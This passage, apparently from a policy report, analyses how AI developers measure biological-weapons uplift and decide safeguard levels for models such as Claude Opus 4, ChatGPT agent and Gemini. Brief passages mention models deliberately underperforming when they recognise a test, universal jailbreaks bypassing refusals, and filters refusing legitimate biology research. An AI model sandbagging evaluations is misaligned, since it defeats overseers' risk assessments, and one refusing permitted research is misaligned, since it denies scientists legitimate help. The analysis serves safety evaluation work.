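On VCT, novices averaged 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, while experts without AI averaged 22.2 percent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and some novices had experience testing language models, which an ordinary beginner would not have. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 percent of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure counts people who did not mention a problem, so it is weaker evidence than a direct measurement of how often the safeguards worked.

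*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, cautiously concludes from the two studies that AI helps with thinking and not with handling equipment. A later analysis of the laboratory data complicates this conclusion. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and other researchers at SecureBio and RAND went through the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original data suggested that 56 of the 60 people who reached this step had chosen the right materials. Only 12 completed the task, so the hands-on part looked like the obstacle.

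Many of the 56 had requested a wide range of materials that happened to include the right ones. Their notebooks showed that, in their last attempt, only 29 people used a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. People who chose correctly were probably more able than the rest, so this figure may be too high for novices in general. Still, the models had often given wrong advice at a step where they should have been most useful.

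Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Since the trial, Anthropic has moved from Claude Opus 4.1 to Fable 5 and then to Mythos 5.2. The forecasters who knew the 2025 result still expected only 7 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, but they made that forecast before the reanalysis came out.

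Time is a bigger obstacle than money to running a good trial. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than LAB-Bench did, but according to METR it took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. A developer normally has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a quicker trial. Reflection had novices draft plans with either its new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and graded the plans against 14 criteria. The comparison concerns marginal risk, meaning the risk Beam adds beyond that of Kimi K3, so a small difference would not mean that either model is harmless. One participant accounted for about 85 percent of the Kimi group's combined score, so one person could have changed the result. Reflection acknowledges that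 the result is not statistically significant and that nobody checked the plans in a laboratory.

### Four gaps between a score and the real risk

Every result discussed so far comes from a proxy task, which can overstate or understate the real risk. Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and split the work into separate tasks, which made success easier than it would be for someone starting from nothing. But a real attacker could take longer than the eight weeks participants had, and might be much more determined than a paid volunteer.

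What a trial can show also depends on who takes part. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for measuring how much closer a model brings a particular actor to causing harm. A novice lacks almost everything needed, while a trained biologist may lack only one or two things that a model could supply. A trial in which novices fail therefore gives little reassurance about biologists. The higher thresholds concern expert teams working on novel threats. METR expects trials of such teams to be substantially harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define. Even for ordinary laboratory work, nobody can reliably infer practical ability from a benchmark score. In October 2026 the Hewlett Foundation gave $3.4 million to a group studying that relationship, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett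 Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

People also disagree about how far the need for hands-on skill protects against misuse. The SecureBio essay *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that critics treat very different abilities as one barrier. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The essay argues that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills, and cites the thousands of students who enter biological engineering competitions every year.

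Those students usually have teachers, and most of the novices in the laboratory trial failed even with eight weeks and all the equipment they needed. But more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at one core task that the researchers had expected to be difficult because of the unwritten skill involved. The reanalysis also attributes some of the failures to the models' advice rather than the participants' lack of hands-on skill. The need for such skill is clearly an obstacle at some steps, but how much it matters varies greatly from task to task, which weakens it as a general reason for a developer to conclude that risk is low.

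Tests with people make the problem of incomplete elicitation worse because they measure the user's skill as well as the model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices who were using them. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 60.5 percent and novices with AI scored 42.2 percent. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could analyse pictures of an experiment. More use alone would not have fixed this, since heavier users did no better at the one task where the researchers checked. People may need practice that four hours of training does not provide. Outside developers can also spend months building tools that make a released model more useful, and a test before release will miss those gains.

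The last gap concerns benchmarks on which models already exceed experts. METR says benchmarks alone are no longer enough to assess the risk, because models have overtaken experts on most of them. Researchers often call such a benchmark saturated, but they also use the word for one that can no longer show which of two models is stronger. Ho and Berg criticise Anthropic for describing VCT as saturated in 2025, when the best model scored under 44 percent. VCT could still be used to compare models then, but it could no longer support a rule-out by showing that a model fell short of an expert. Harder questions restore that ability only briefly, since models beat most new benchmarks within months.

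METR suggests that developers keep running benchmarks on every model and run large trials about twice a year to check what the benchmark scores mean. If a developer discovers between trials that it released a model whose safeguards were too weak, it could tighten them, so METR thinks a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable. This approach does not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot take the model back.

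### From test results to an estimate of risk

Even a perfect measurement of uplift would not show how many more attacks to expect. Developers usually rely on a judgment expressed in words instead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Readers cannot tell from this whether Anthropic means one chance in a hundred or one in ten thousand, or what test result would change the rating.

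Righetti (2025) tried to quantify this risk in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a paper for the research organisation GovAI. Righetti, also a senior author of the laboratory trial, considered a hypothetical AI system that would enable an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus and would also help them plan an attack. Righetti estimates that, without further protections, the system would raise the yearly probability that an individual or very small group causes an epidemic from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent. This would mean about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, an average that reflects a small chance of a very large disaster. Righetti concludes that this would count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework.

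Righetti estimates about a sevenfold increase, but the uncertainty is much larger. The range for the higher probability is 0.15 to 13 percent, nearly a hundredfold. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and estimated a median rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. They made their estimates within Righetti's model, so their agreement does little to confirm its structure. The analysis also leaves out states and other kinds of attack.

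In the laboratory trial, slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it. But the margin of error was wide enough to include a gain of about 10 percentage points, and the tasks were simpler than the ones in Righetti's scenario.

Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how trial results would change their view of the danger. The forecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after they learned the trial's result. It would be 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of people succeeded with AI and only 5 percent without. The middle half of the initial forecasts ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent. The forecasts moved much closer together after the forecasters saw the trial result and one another's answers,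 though people who see one another's answers tend to converge anyway.

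## What made developers move a model to the higher level?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, and in July OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High in biology. Each was its company's first model at the higher level for biological risk, although neither company had concluded that its model had crossed the threshold.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic chose the higher level before it had finished testing the model. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to stay at ASL-2, but it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach the threshold soon. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections whether or not it had established a need for them. It wanted them ready before they were required,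 and it expected to need practice in running them.

Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, and some outside red-teamers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. On release day, Anthropic was still working out whether ASL-3 was necessary, and it kept open the option of returning the model to ASL-2.

Anthropic called its decision to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 a precaution, but the decision was less voluntary than that suggests. Anthropic's policy at the time required the higher level for any model that reached the threshold and for any model it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below it, so an unfinished evaluation was enough. This is why the system card lists ASL-3 as "required" for Opus 4, although the company said elsewhere that it had not determined whether the model's capabilities called for it.

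### One trial, two models

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, alongside Opus 4 and kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. Anthropic had tested both models in the same trial, in which people planned how to acquire a weapon. Some participants used an unrestricted Claude, while a control group had only basic internet resources. Each group had eight to ten contractors, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans.

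The control group averaged 25 percent, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. Anthropic divided each model group's average by the control group's and reported an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. According to its threat analysis, an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and five times or more would add significant risk. With the control group at 25 percent, a model group would have needed to average 70 percent to reach 2.8 times.

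Opus 4's result was about seven points below the limit for acceptable risk, but Anthropic still gave the model the higher safeguard level because it thought the result was too close to the limit to rule out the danger. If Anthropic had applied the limit mechanically, the trial would have supported ASL-2 for both models.

Reading the uplift figure mechanically would have been unwise because the scores behind it were uncertain. Anthropic reports error bands of plus or minus 13 points for the control group and for Opus 4, and 11 for Sonnet 4. The uplift figure is a model group's score divided by the control group's low score, so a small change in the control score moves it a lot. If the control group had averaged 22.5 percent instead of 25, Opus 4 would have reached 2.8 with the same score. In a group this small, one participant scoring 20 to 25 points lower would have been enough to cause that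 drop. For Sonnet 4 to reach 2.8, the control group would have had to average 15 percent, but even that is within the control group's error band.

Anthropic does not say what the bands represent. If they are standard deviations, which measure how much participants' scores varied, the averages are fairly precise and Opus 4 clearly helped people more than Sonnet 4 did. If they are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of the average, the usual 95 percent intervals would be more than twice as wide as the bands, and the trial could not reliably distinguish the two models. The bands could also already be 95 percent intervals. On all three readings, a true uplift above 2.8 is quite plausible for Opus 4 and much less likely for Sonnet 4, though only the standard deviation reading comes close to ruling it out for Sonnet 4.

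Anthropic ran the trial with an earlier version of Sonnet 4, probably weaker than the released one, so 1.70 may be too low. But every participant, including those who used Opus 4, made at least one critical error.

Anthropic also had results from other tests:

| Test | Anthropic's criterion | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable at 2.8 times or less; significant added risk at 5 times or more | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
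| Long virology task 1 | Rule-out below 50%; evidence of danger above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on more than 80% | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | At least the expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Expert red-teaming | No fixed line | Substantially more risk at some steps | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |

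The virology tasks and the red-teaming support the distinction between the models better than the trial alone does. In one task, Opus 4 passed the threshold Anthropic had set as positive evidence of danger. The knowledge questions did not separate the models, and Sonnet 3.7 had already scored above the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test while at ASL-2.

Sonnet 4 scored above 50 percent on both virology tasks, which put it in the middle zone where Anthropic's own criteria called for more evaluation. Anthropic pointed out that Sonnet 4 was below the 80 percent mark, but this only means that the tasks had not shown the model to be dangerous, and for Opus 4 the company had asked for more than that. A better argument for ASL-2 is that Sonnet 4 resembled Sonnet 3.7, which was already public at that level. Sonnet 3.7's uplift in the planning trial was 1.53 times, and Deloitte's red-teamers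 found that the two models performed similarly. Anthropic planned further tests of Sonnet 4 but did not expect them to change its decision.

### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI rates a model as High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model met this threshold. OpenAI applied the High safeguards anyway because its earlier models had been on the cusp of the threshold and this one was slightly better. It reasoned that a series of gains could carry a model across the threshold even if each one looked minor.

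OpenAI's own tests gave little sign of a jump in the agent's abilities. On questions about correcting faulty laboratory procedures, the agent scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but lower than the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. It did no better than earlier models on virology questions with images. On questions about unwritten laboratory knowledge, it beat most individual experts, but so did the other models in the comparison, and none matched the score the experts' most common answers would have earned.

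The clearest gains were in finding and combining published sources. Eight members of SecureBio's AI team tested a version of the agent without refusal training and found that it performed about as well as o3, except on tasks that required combining many sources, where it did better. The agent answered four of ten very hard questions correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that relied on literature search and that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison shows a new strength but not how much better the agent was overall.

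OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity and biosafety experts to spend three to five hours each with the unrestricted model. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could help people significantly, especially graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They thought an inexperienced user would still need practical skill and judgment, and that some of the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. They saw the real threat as a resourceful, persistent novice. OpenAI treated help to expert users as a second route to harm and says it addressed this before launch too.

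The company then tested novices directly. Contractors with scientific or technical training outside biology took two one-hour written quizzes, one with search engines and other ordinary resources and the other with ChatGPT agent. On one topic, the average score was 44.7 percent without the agent and 50.5 percent with it. On the other, the averages were 37.8 and 36.9 percent, respectively. Each average came from 33 to 48 people, several times as many as in Anthropic's groups. The error margins, which OpenAI states are 95 percent confidence intervals, run from about 4 to 10 points, so neither difference is clearly distinguishable from chance.

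OpenAI designed the experiment to detect a large effect, at least 0.6 standard deviations, and tested whether the benefit exceeded that. The result is evidence against a large benefit, but the experiment could have missed a modest one. An hour of written questions is also weak evidence of what someone could do with weeks of help.

More importantly, participants used a pre-release version of the product, and OpenAI reports the experiment as a test of its safeguards. Low scores could mean that the model had little to add or that its safeguards blocked useful answers. The result therefore does not contradict the High classification, which concerns what the model could do without safeguards. Anthropic tested that more directly by removing the safeguards in its trial. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison from the same month that covered seven developers,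 credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial.

### The argument from precaution

Both companies moved their model to the higher level because they could not show that it was safe at the lower one. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company did not claim to know that Opus 4 was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

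The argument starts from the premise that wrongly staying at ASL-2 could do more harm than applying ASL-3 unnecessarily. Kaplan said that most of what a terrorist could do might kill ten or a hundred people, whereas COVID killed millions. A developer can later remove safeguards it didn't need. It can also add missing filters later, but it can't take back help that an attacker has already received.

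Even a small chance of danger can therefore justify expensive safeguards. Righetti's hypothetical system would cause about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year without protections. If a developer thought there was a 1 percent chance that its model was such a system, releasing it unprotected would mean about 120 expected deaths a year. Righetti's figure is very uncertain, and real safeguards would prevent only some of the harm, but a developer can still have reason to act without thinking the danger likely.

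Anthropic found that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach the threshold, which strengthens the case for acting before there is proof. A developer that waits for proof must either hold the model back or release it with weaker protections when doubt is greatest. OpenAI's point about small gains also matters, because a developer that compares each model only with the one before it may never see a difference big enough to act on. The comparison between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 has this weakness.

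The main difficulty is deciding how much doubt to accept when keeping a model at the lower level, because no amount of testing can rule out a danger completely. Neither company expressed this as a probability. Anthropic set numerical criteria for individual tests, but it overrode the planning criterion for Opus 4 and accepted middling virology scores for Sonnet 4. Each choice is defensible, but an outsider could not have predicted both from the published criteria.

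### Objections and replies

When ChatGPT agent came out, OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak responded to the objection that the companies had raised an alarm without evidence (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...*). He wrote that models may have only repeated what a search would find in 2024, but that this was no longer true and the risk was "very real". Yet he conceded that he could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm. OpenAI's results support this concession better than they support the confident tone of his other claims.

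The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later tested models of the same generation as Opus 4 and found no increase in the share of novices who completed the work. This suggests that the immediate danger was smaller than some public statements implied. The result does not make the decisions unreasonable, since neither company had it in 2025 and the trial could have missed a moderate effect. It matters more for whether Anthropic should have used its option to return Opus 4 to ASL-2. In February 2026 Anthropic still described Sonnet 4 as its most capable model with only ASL-2 protections, so it had not moved the stronger Opus 4 back. Doubt seems to be enough to raise a model's level, but the level could not be lowered again until someone resolved that doubt.

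Marketing may well influence how a company words its warnings, but it is a weak explanation for accepting filters that turn away paying users. The more cynical objection that the warnings are marketing assumes that customers will think a product is powerful if it could help build a weapon. But developers also have the incentive to under-report danger that Ho and Berg described. Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic did not want to affect its customers, at a time when Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year. OpenAI also published an experiment in which novices gained little from its product, a result that would not help sell it as powerful.

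The filters block some legitimate research, and scientists have complained about this. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent never to give detailed practical help on dual-use topics, which include work on vaccines and medicines. It also set its monitoring system to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible, even though this meant more false alarms. About a third of what the system flagged in a deliberately difficult set of examples was harmless. The specialists who attacked the safeguards reported 25 cases in which the model seemed too cautious about safe biology.

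The companies reply that they can block a narrow range of content and make exceptions for researchers they trust. Kaplan said that Anthropic was trying to stop only the most destructive misuses, and the company already had a process for exempting vetted customers from some filters. OpenAI was still building its trusted access programme when it launched the agent. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, an essay for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Teran praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence but asked how the programme would balance research needs against security. This objection applies less to the classification than to the filters that follow from it, because a model classified as High can still answer most biology questions if its filters are precise enough.

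### How developers classified later models

OpenAI classified the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High "similarly to ChatGPT agent". According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, OpenAI's page for that model included the same statement about lacking definitive evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classified all three models in the family as High, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

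OpenAI was still relying on precaution in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and compares each score with a level based on expert performance. Because the model refuses some questions, the company also calculates an upper limit on its score by counting every refusal as correct.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
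|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four tests as above their thresholds, though the multiple-choice test is above only after the adjustment for refusals. The company is considering retiring that test and the one on unpublished procedures, because models may have become too good at them for the scores to be informative. Without those two, one test is above its threshold and one is below. OpenAI concluded that it should treat Astra as High "precautionarily", and added that laboratory trials might change this conclusion. More than a year after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had a much more capable model but still lacked decisive evidence about novices.

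Google DeepMind's determinations are harder to compare with these. When Ho and Berg reviewed developers' reports in June 2025, neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI had stated what score on each biology test would be worrying, so readers could not tell from Gemini 2.5 Pro's results how close it was to the higher level. Google DeepMind also has less need to classify a model at the higher level when it is unsure, because its alert thresholds let it start preparing before it decides.

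At Anthropic and OpenAI, precaution has become the default for the strongest models. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 in February 2026, and in August OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity, announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. In biology, though, OpenAI's High classification now covers both its most powerful model and the cheapest member of the GPT-5.6 family, so outsiders can no longer tell from the label alone how much help a particular model could give.

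## What reasons are given for leaving a model at a lower level?

Developers give four main reasons for leaving a model at a lower safeguard level. They argue that the model scored below the threshold, that it is no stronger than a model they already accepted at that level, that it reached a warning line but not the threshold, or that attackers can get similar help elsewhere. Many decisions combine two or more of these reasons, and some developers release models without publishing any reason.

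### The model scored below the threshold

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 at ASL-2 in February 2025, and the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* explains why in detail. Such an argument holds only if the tests cover the abilities an attacker would need and the testers have brought out the model's full ability. The scores must also be far enough below the threshold that measurement error could not explain the gap. Anthropic's policy explicitly required such a margin, allowing a model to stay at ASL-2 only if it was "sufficiently far" below the threshold.

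Anthropic ran its weapon-planning trial with outside contractors and its own employees, giving each participant 12 hours over two days. The contractors averaged 24 percent without Claude and 50 percent with it, and the employees averaged 27 and 57 percent. Both groups did about 2.1 times as well with the model, which was below the limit of 2.8 times that Anthropic also used later for Claude Opus 4. One employee scored 91 percent, but even the best plan contained critical mistakes. Anthropic considered the limit cautious because it had calculated the figure for a real attempt, which also requires materials, equipment, hands-on skill and persistence, but applied it to the easier task of writing a plan.

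The measurements were too imprecise to place Sonnet 3.7's uplift clearly below the limit of 2.8 times. Anthropic gives error bands of about 20 points for the people who used Claude, and the contractors would have reached the limit with an average of 67 percent, which is within their band. Anthropic first put the model's uplift at 2.1 times and later at 1.53, perhaps because the participants or the version of the model were different. That difference of 0.57 is almost as large as the 0.7 by which the first figure fell short of the limit. Sonnet 4's uplift was 1.70, so it would have looked weaker than Sonnet 3.7 if Anthropic had compared it with the original figure.

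Other results were mixed. On a long virology task, Sonnet 3.7 scored 69.7 percent, above Anthropic's 50 percent limit for ruling out danger but below the 80 percent it treats as evidence of danger. The model did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about weapons, well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. Deloitte's specialists found it sometimes more useful than the previous Claude model, but thought its errors would still have prevented real-world success.

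Anthropic made a serious effort to avoid weak elicitation, a common objection to rule-outs. It tested versions of the model without safeguards, gave them software tools and time to reason, and revised its prompts after studying failures. It also measured success against what people could do with the tools of 2023, so matching newer AI systems did not count in the model's favor. But it did not repeat the human trials on the version it released. It checked that this version's automated scores fell within the range of earlier versions' scores, although such scores are a poor guide to how much a model helps people.

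A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* asked why the Responsible Scaling Policy left the exact threshold undefined instead of including the numerical limits. The question is fair, because a company can more easily change or ignore a limit that appears only in a system card. Anthropic erred towards caution when it set aside the 2.8 limit for Opus 4, but outsiders cannot rely much on a limit in the next case if the company can set it aside.

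The results make it likely that Sonnet 3.7 was below the threshold, but they are weaker support for the claim that it was far enough below. Anthropic responded to this doubt by speeding up work on stronger filters, which was reasonable for a model that stays on the company's own servers.

### The model is no stronger than one already accepted

Testing every model with people would be slow and expensive, so developers often compare a new model with an older one. This comparison supports leaving the new model at the lower level if the older model was safe there and the new one is no better at anything an attacker needs. Conditions outside the models must also be much the same as when the developer accepted the older one, because new software tools, for example, could have made both models more useful to an attacker since then.

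Since Opus 4, Anthropic has required ASL-3 for every model with similar or greater general capabilities, as judged by automated tests. It reserves the expensive human trials for weaker models that might qualify for ASL-2. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, because a trial of a stronger model would be unlikely to change its safeguards. Under this policy, a strong model gets the higher level without anyone having to prove it dangerous, but the public learns less about how much the strongest models help people. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still used the Opus 4 planning trial as its evidence for Claude Opus 4.6.

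Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports only automated tests of the biological abilities of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model from October 2025. It reports no human trial or expert red-teaming, although the model looked like the kind for which Anthropic was reserving its trials. Anthropic compared the results with those of Sonnet 4, which was already at ASL-2.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
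|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 32% | 36% |
| Long virology task 1 | 76% | 60% |
| Long virology task 2 | 17% | 58% |
| LAB-Bench: laboratory protocols | 69% | 74% |
| LAB-Bench: DNA and protein sequences | 66% | 68% |
| LAB-Bench: cloning | 45% | 49% |
| LAB-Bench: reading figures | 49% | 40% |

Anthropic concluded that Haiku 4.5 performed similarly to Sonnet 4 and remained "well below" the ASL-3 thresholds. The table supports the claim of similarity except on the two virology tasks. Most of the other gaps are five points or less, too small to rank the models. Sonnet 4's original system card listed its scores on the virology tasks as 55 and 63.5 percent, so two reports on the same model can differ by about five points.

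"Well below" is harder to accept for the first virology task, where Haiku 4.5 scored only four points under the 80 percent mark. Anthropic said the model's skill was not robust, because it had done very badly on a similar part of the second task. Robustness matters because an attacker without expertise needs reliable advice throughout a long project. Still, a model may be dangerous even if it is good at only one route to a weapon, and weak results elsewhere do not rule that out. To avoid underrating the model, Anthropic tested several versions, some without safeguards, and reported results for the one that scored highest on most tests.

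Anthropic compared Haiku 4.5 with Sonnet 4, which it had kept at ASL-2 largely because that model resembled Sonnet 3.7. When each model is compared with the one before it, small gains can add up unnoticed. A developer can prevent this by comparing every new model with the same fixed reference, as Anthropic does when it uses Opus 4 to decide which models need ASL-3.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires Google DeepMind to fully assess a new version of a model only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the company believes the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. The second condition avoids full assessments of harmless improvements, but staff must judge how important a change is before they have fully tested it.

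Safety at ASL-2 depends almost entirely on judging the model's capabilities correctly. Anthropic acknowledges that widely known universal jailbreaks can bypass the refusals of most AI models that lack classifier guards. Its baseline protections are mainly refusal training, usage rules and ways to report problems, so a determined attacker could probably use most of an ASL-2 model's ability. Anthropic argues that these models would contribute little catastrophic risk "even if fully accessible" to attackers. If that is wrong, or if new tools make an old model more dangerous, the company can still add filters after release.

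### The model reached a warning line but not the threshold

Google DeepMind can argue that a model has reached an alert threshold but is still below the Critical Capability Level. To support this argument, the company needs another way to measure how far the model is from that level, because its routine tests have already produced a worrying result.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in 2025. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the critical capability level (CCL), but later analysis "confirmed" that it had not. In such cases, Google labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies mitigations accordingly. Anthropic and OpenAI took a similar precaution with Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent but, unlike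 them, Google later decided that its model was below the critical level. Google reports that outcome in a single sentence, so readers cannot judge whether the later analysis was strong enough to override the first result.

The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, did not reach even the alert threshold, although it was not obviously weaker than Deep Think. Its LAB-Bench scores improved significantly, including a notable gain over Deep Think on cloning questions, and its VCT score did not change significantly. But between the two models, Google had revised its framework to focus more directly on expected real-world harm and less on capability in isolation, and it describes the new version as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

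Changing a warning line after a model has crossed it is sometimes right, even though it looks bad. If the line is too low, every new model will cross it, and crossing it will give no useful information. Google also had evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was of limited use to an attacker. Its answers to open-ended questions were generally accurate but offered little that was not already on the web and lacked the detail an attacker would need. Expert red-teamers found that in biology it mostly saved time by bringing together public information. Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial of novices that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. This appears to be the trial that Hong and colleagues later published, which found no increase in completion rates.

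Some of this evidence is less reassuring than it seems. Outside testers thought Gemini 3 Pro might save time for technically trained users but help people with less training very little or even hinder them. Google's critical level covers actors with low to medium resources, which can include a trained scientist working alone. The laboratory trial used an earlier Gemini model. Google also ran its full set of tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and did only limited testing on the final one, much as Anthropic had done with Sonnet 3.7.

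The new method is more relevant because it estimates expected harm, which is what people care about. But Google calls its harm estimates "highly uncertain", and outsiders can check a test score more easily than a judgment about expected harm. The classification had little practical effect here, since Google kept mitigations in place for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. It would matter more if Google later used the same reasoning to remove them.

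The 2026 version of Google's framework makes updating an alert threshold part of the normal procedure. Google may do this when a model reaches the threshold but the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable. The new Tracked Capability Level covers a material risk of attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm, so a model below the critical level can now still need safeguards and a review of the remaining risk before general release.

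Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the model against both the critical and the tracked level. It also addresses whether the model could recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which would weaken any argument based on low scores. Better prompts and tools can reveal abilities that testers missed, but they may not help if the model is underperforming on purpose. As models become better at recognising tests, developers will need separate evidence that low scores are not deliberate.

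### Attackers can get similar help elsewhere

A developer can also argue that a model adds little risk because attackers already have something equivalent. This argument holds only if the alternative is about as capable and as easy to get, and remains available. It also supports a narrower conclusion than the other arguments, because a model that adds little risk may still be dangerous.

OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning in August 2025 when it released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. It concluded that the larger model did not reach High in biology, even allowing for changes an attacker might make. It also found the model weaker than o3, another OpenAI model below High. OpenAI thought gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open-weight models but would not substantially advance them.

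The comparison with o3 leaves an uncomfortably small margin. OpenAI had described its models before ChatGPT agent as on the cusp of High, so a model somewhat weaker than o3 may still be close to that threshold. The comparison with other open models is more persuasive. If attackers could already get nearly the same help from another open model, whose downloaded weights nobody can withdraw, withholding gpt-oss would have denied them little.

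Developers can consider marginal risk when they set a threshold or when they choose safeguards. Amazon builds it into the threshold, which uses public tools as the point of comparison. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so rivals' models cannot affect whether its own model reaches the critical level, but they can affect which safeguards Google then considers sufficient. If another company's public model has reached the same level and has less effective protections, Google may take this as a reason to think its own release is less likely to add much risk. It may also accept weaker security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

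The advantage of Google's approach is that the company must still acknowledge a dangerous capability. It must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, but unlike OpenAI's rule on rivals' releases, Google's clause does not require the company to remain more protective than the rival.

Developers can argue that releasing a model adds little risk when others have similar models. The main objection is that every developer can use this argument at once. If two companies have equally dangerous models, each can point to the other's and say that its own release changes nothing, yet if both had held back, attackers would have had neither. Small increases in risk can also add up. If ten developers in turn each release a model that raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, they raise it by ten points in total, even though none of them added much.

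Marginal risk still matters. A company deciding alone whether to release a model should care what difference its decision makes, and it would be strange to impose expensive restrictions that attackers could avoid by switching to another product. But a small difference is not evidence that the overall situation is safe.

Anthropic reports two levels of risk to try to keep the two questions separate. The first is the risk its models add to that from other developers' systems. The second is the risk the world would face if all developers had models and practices like Anthropic's. A rival's poor safeguards can make the first figure smaller but don't affect the second. A company that had released a dangerous model because others had done so would therefore have to report a high figure for the second.

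In its February 2026 report, Anthropic gave marginal risk and industry-wide risk the same verbal rating for known chemical and biological weapons, so readers cannot tell whether the two risks are equal or only fall into the same broad category. The industry-wide rating also assumes that other developers have Anthropic's filters, which many do not. Even so, reporting both risks is better than reporting marginal risk alone, because Anthropic must then defend a claim that it cannot support by pointing to competitors.

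### Why open weights change the decision

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can revise a decision to leave it at the lower level. If it later finds that it was wrong, it can add a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. It can do none of this once it has published the weights. Anyone can then remove the protections and share the altered copy, and security safeguards no longer serve a purpose because the weights are already public.

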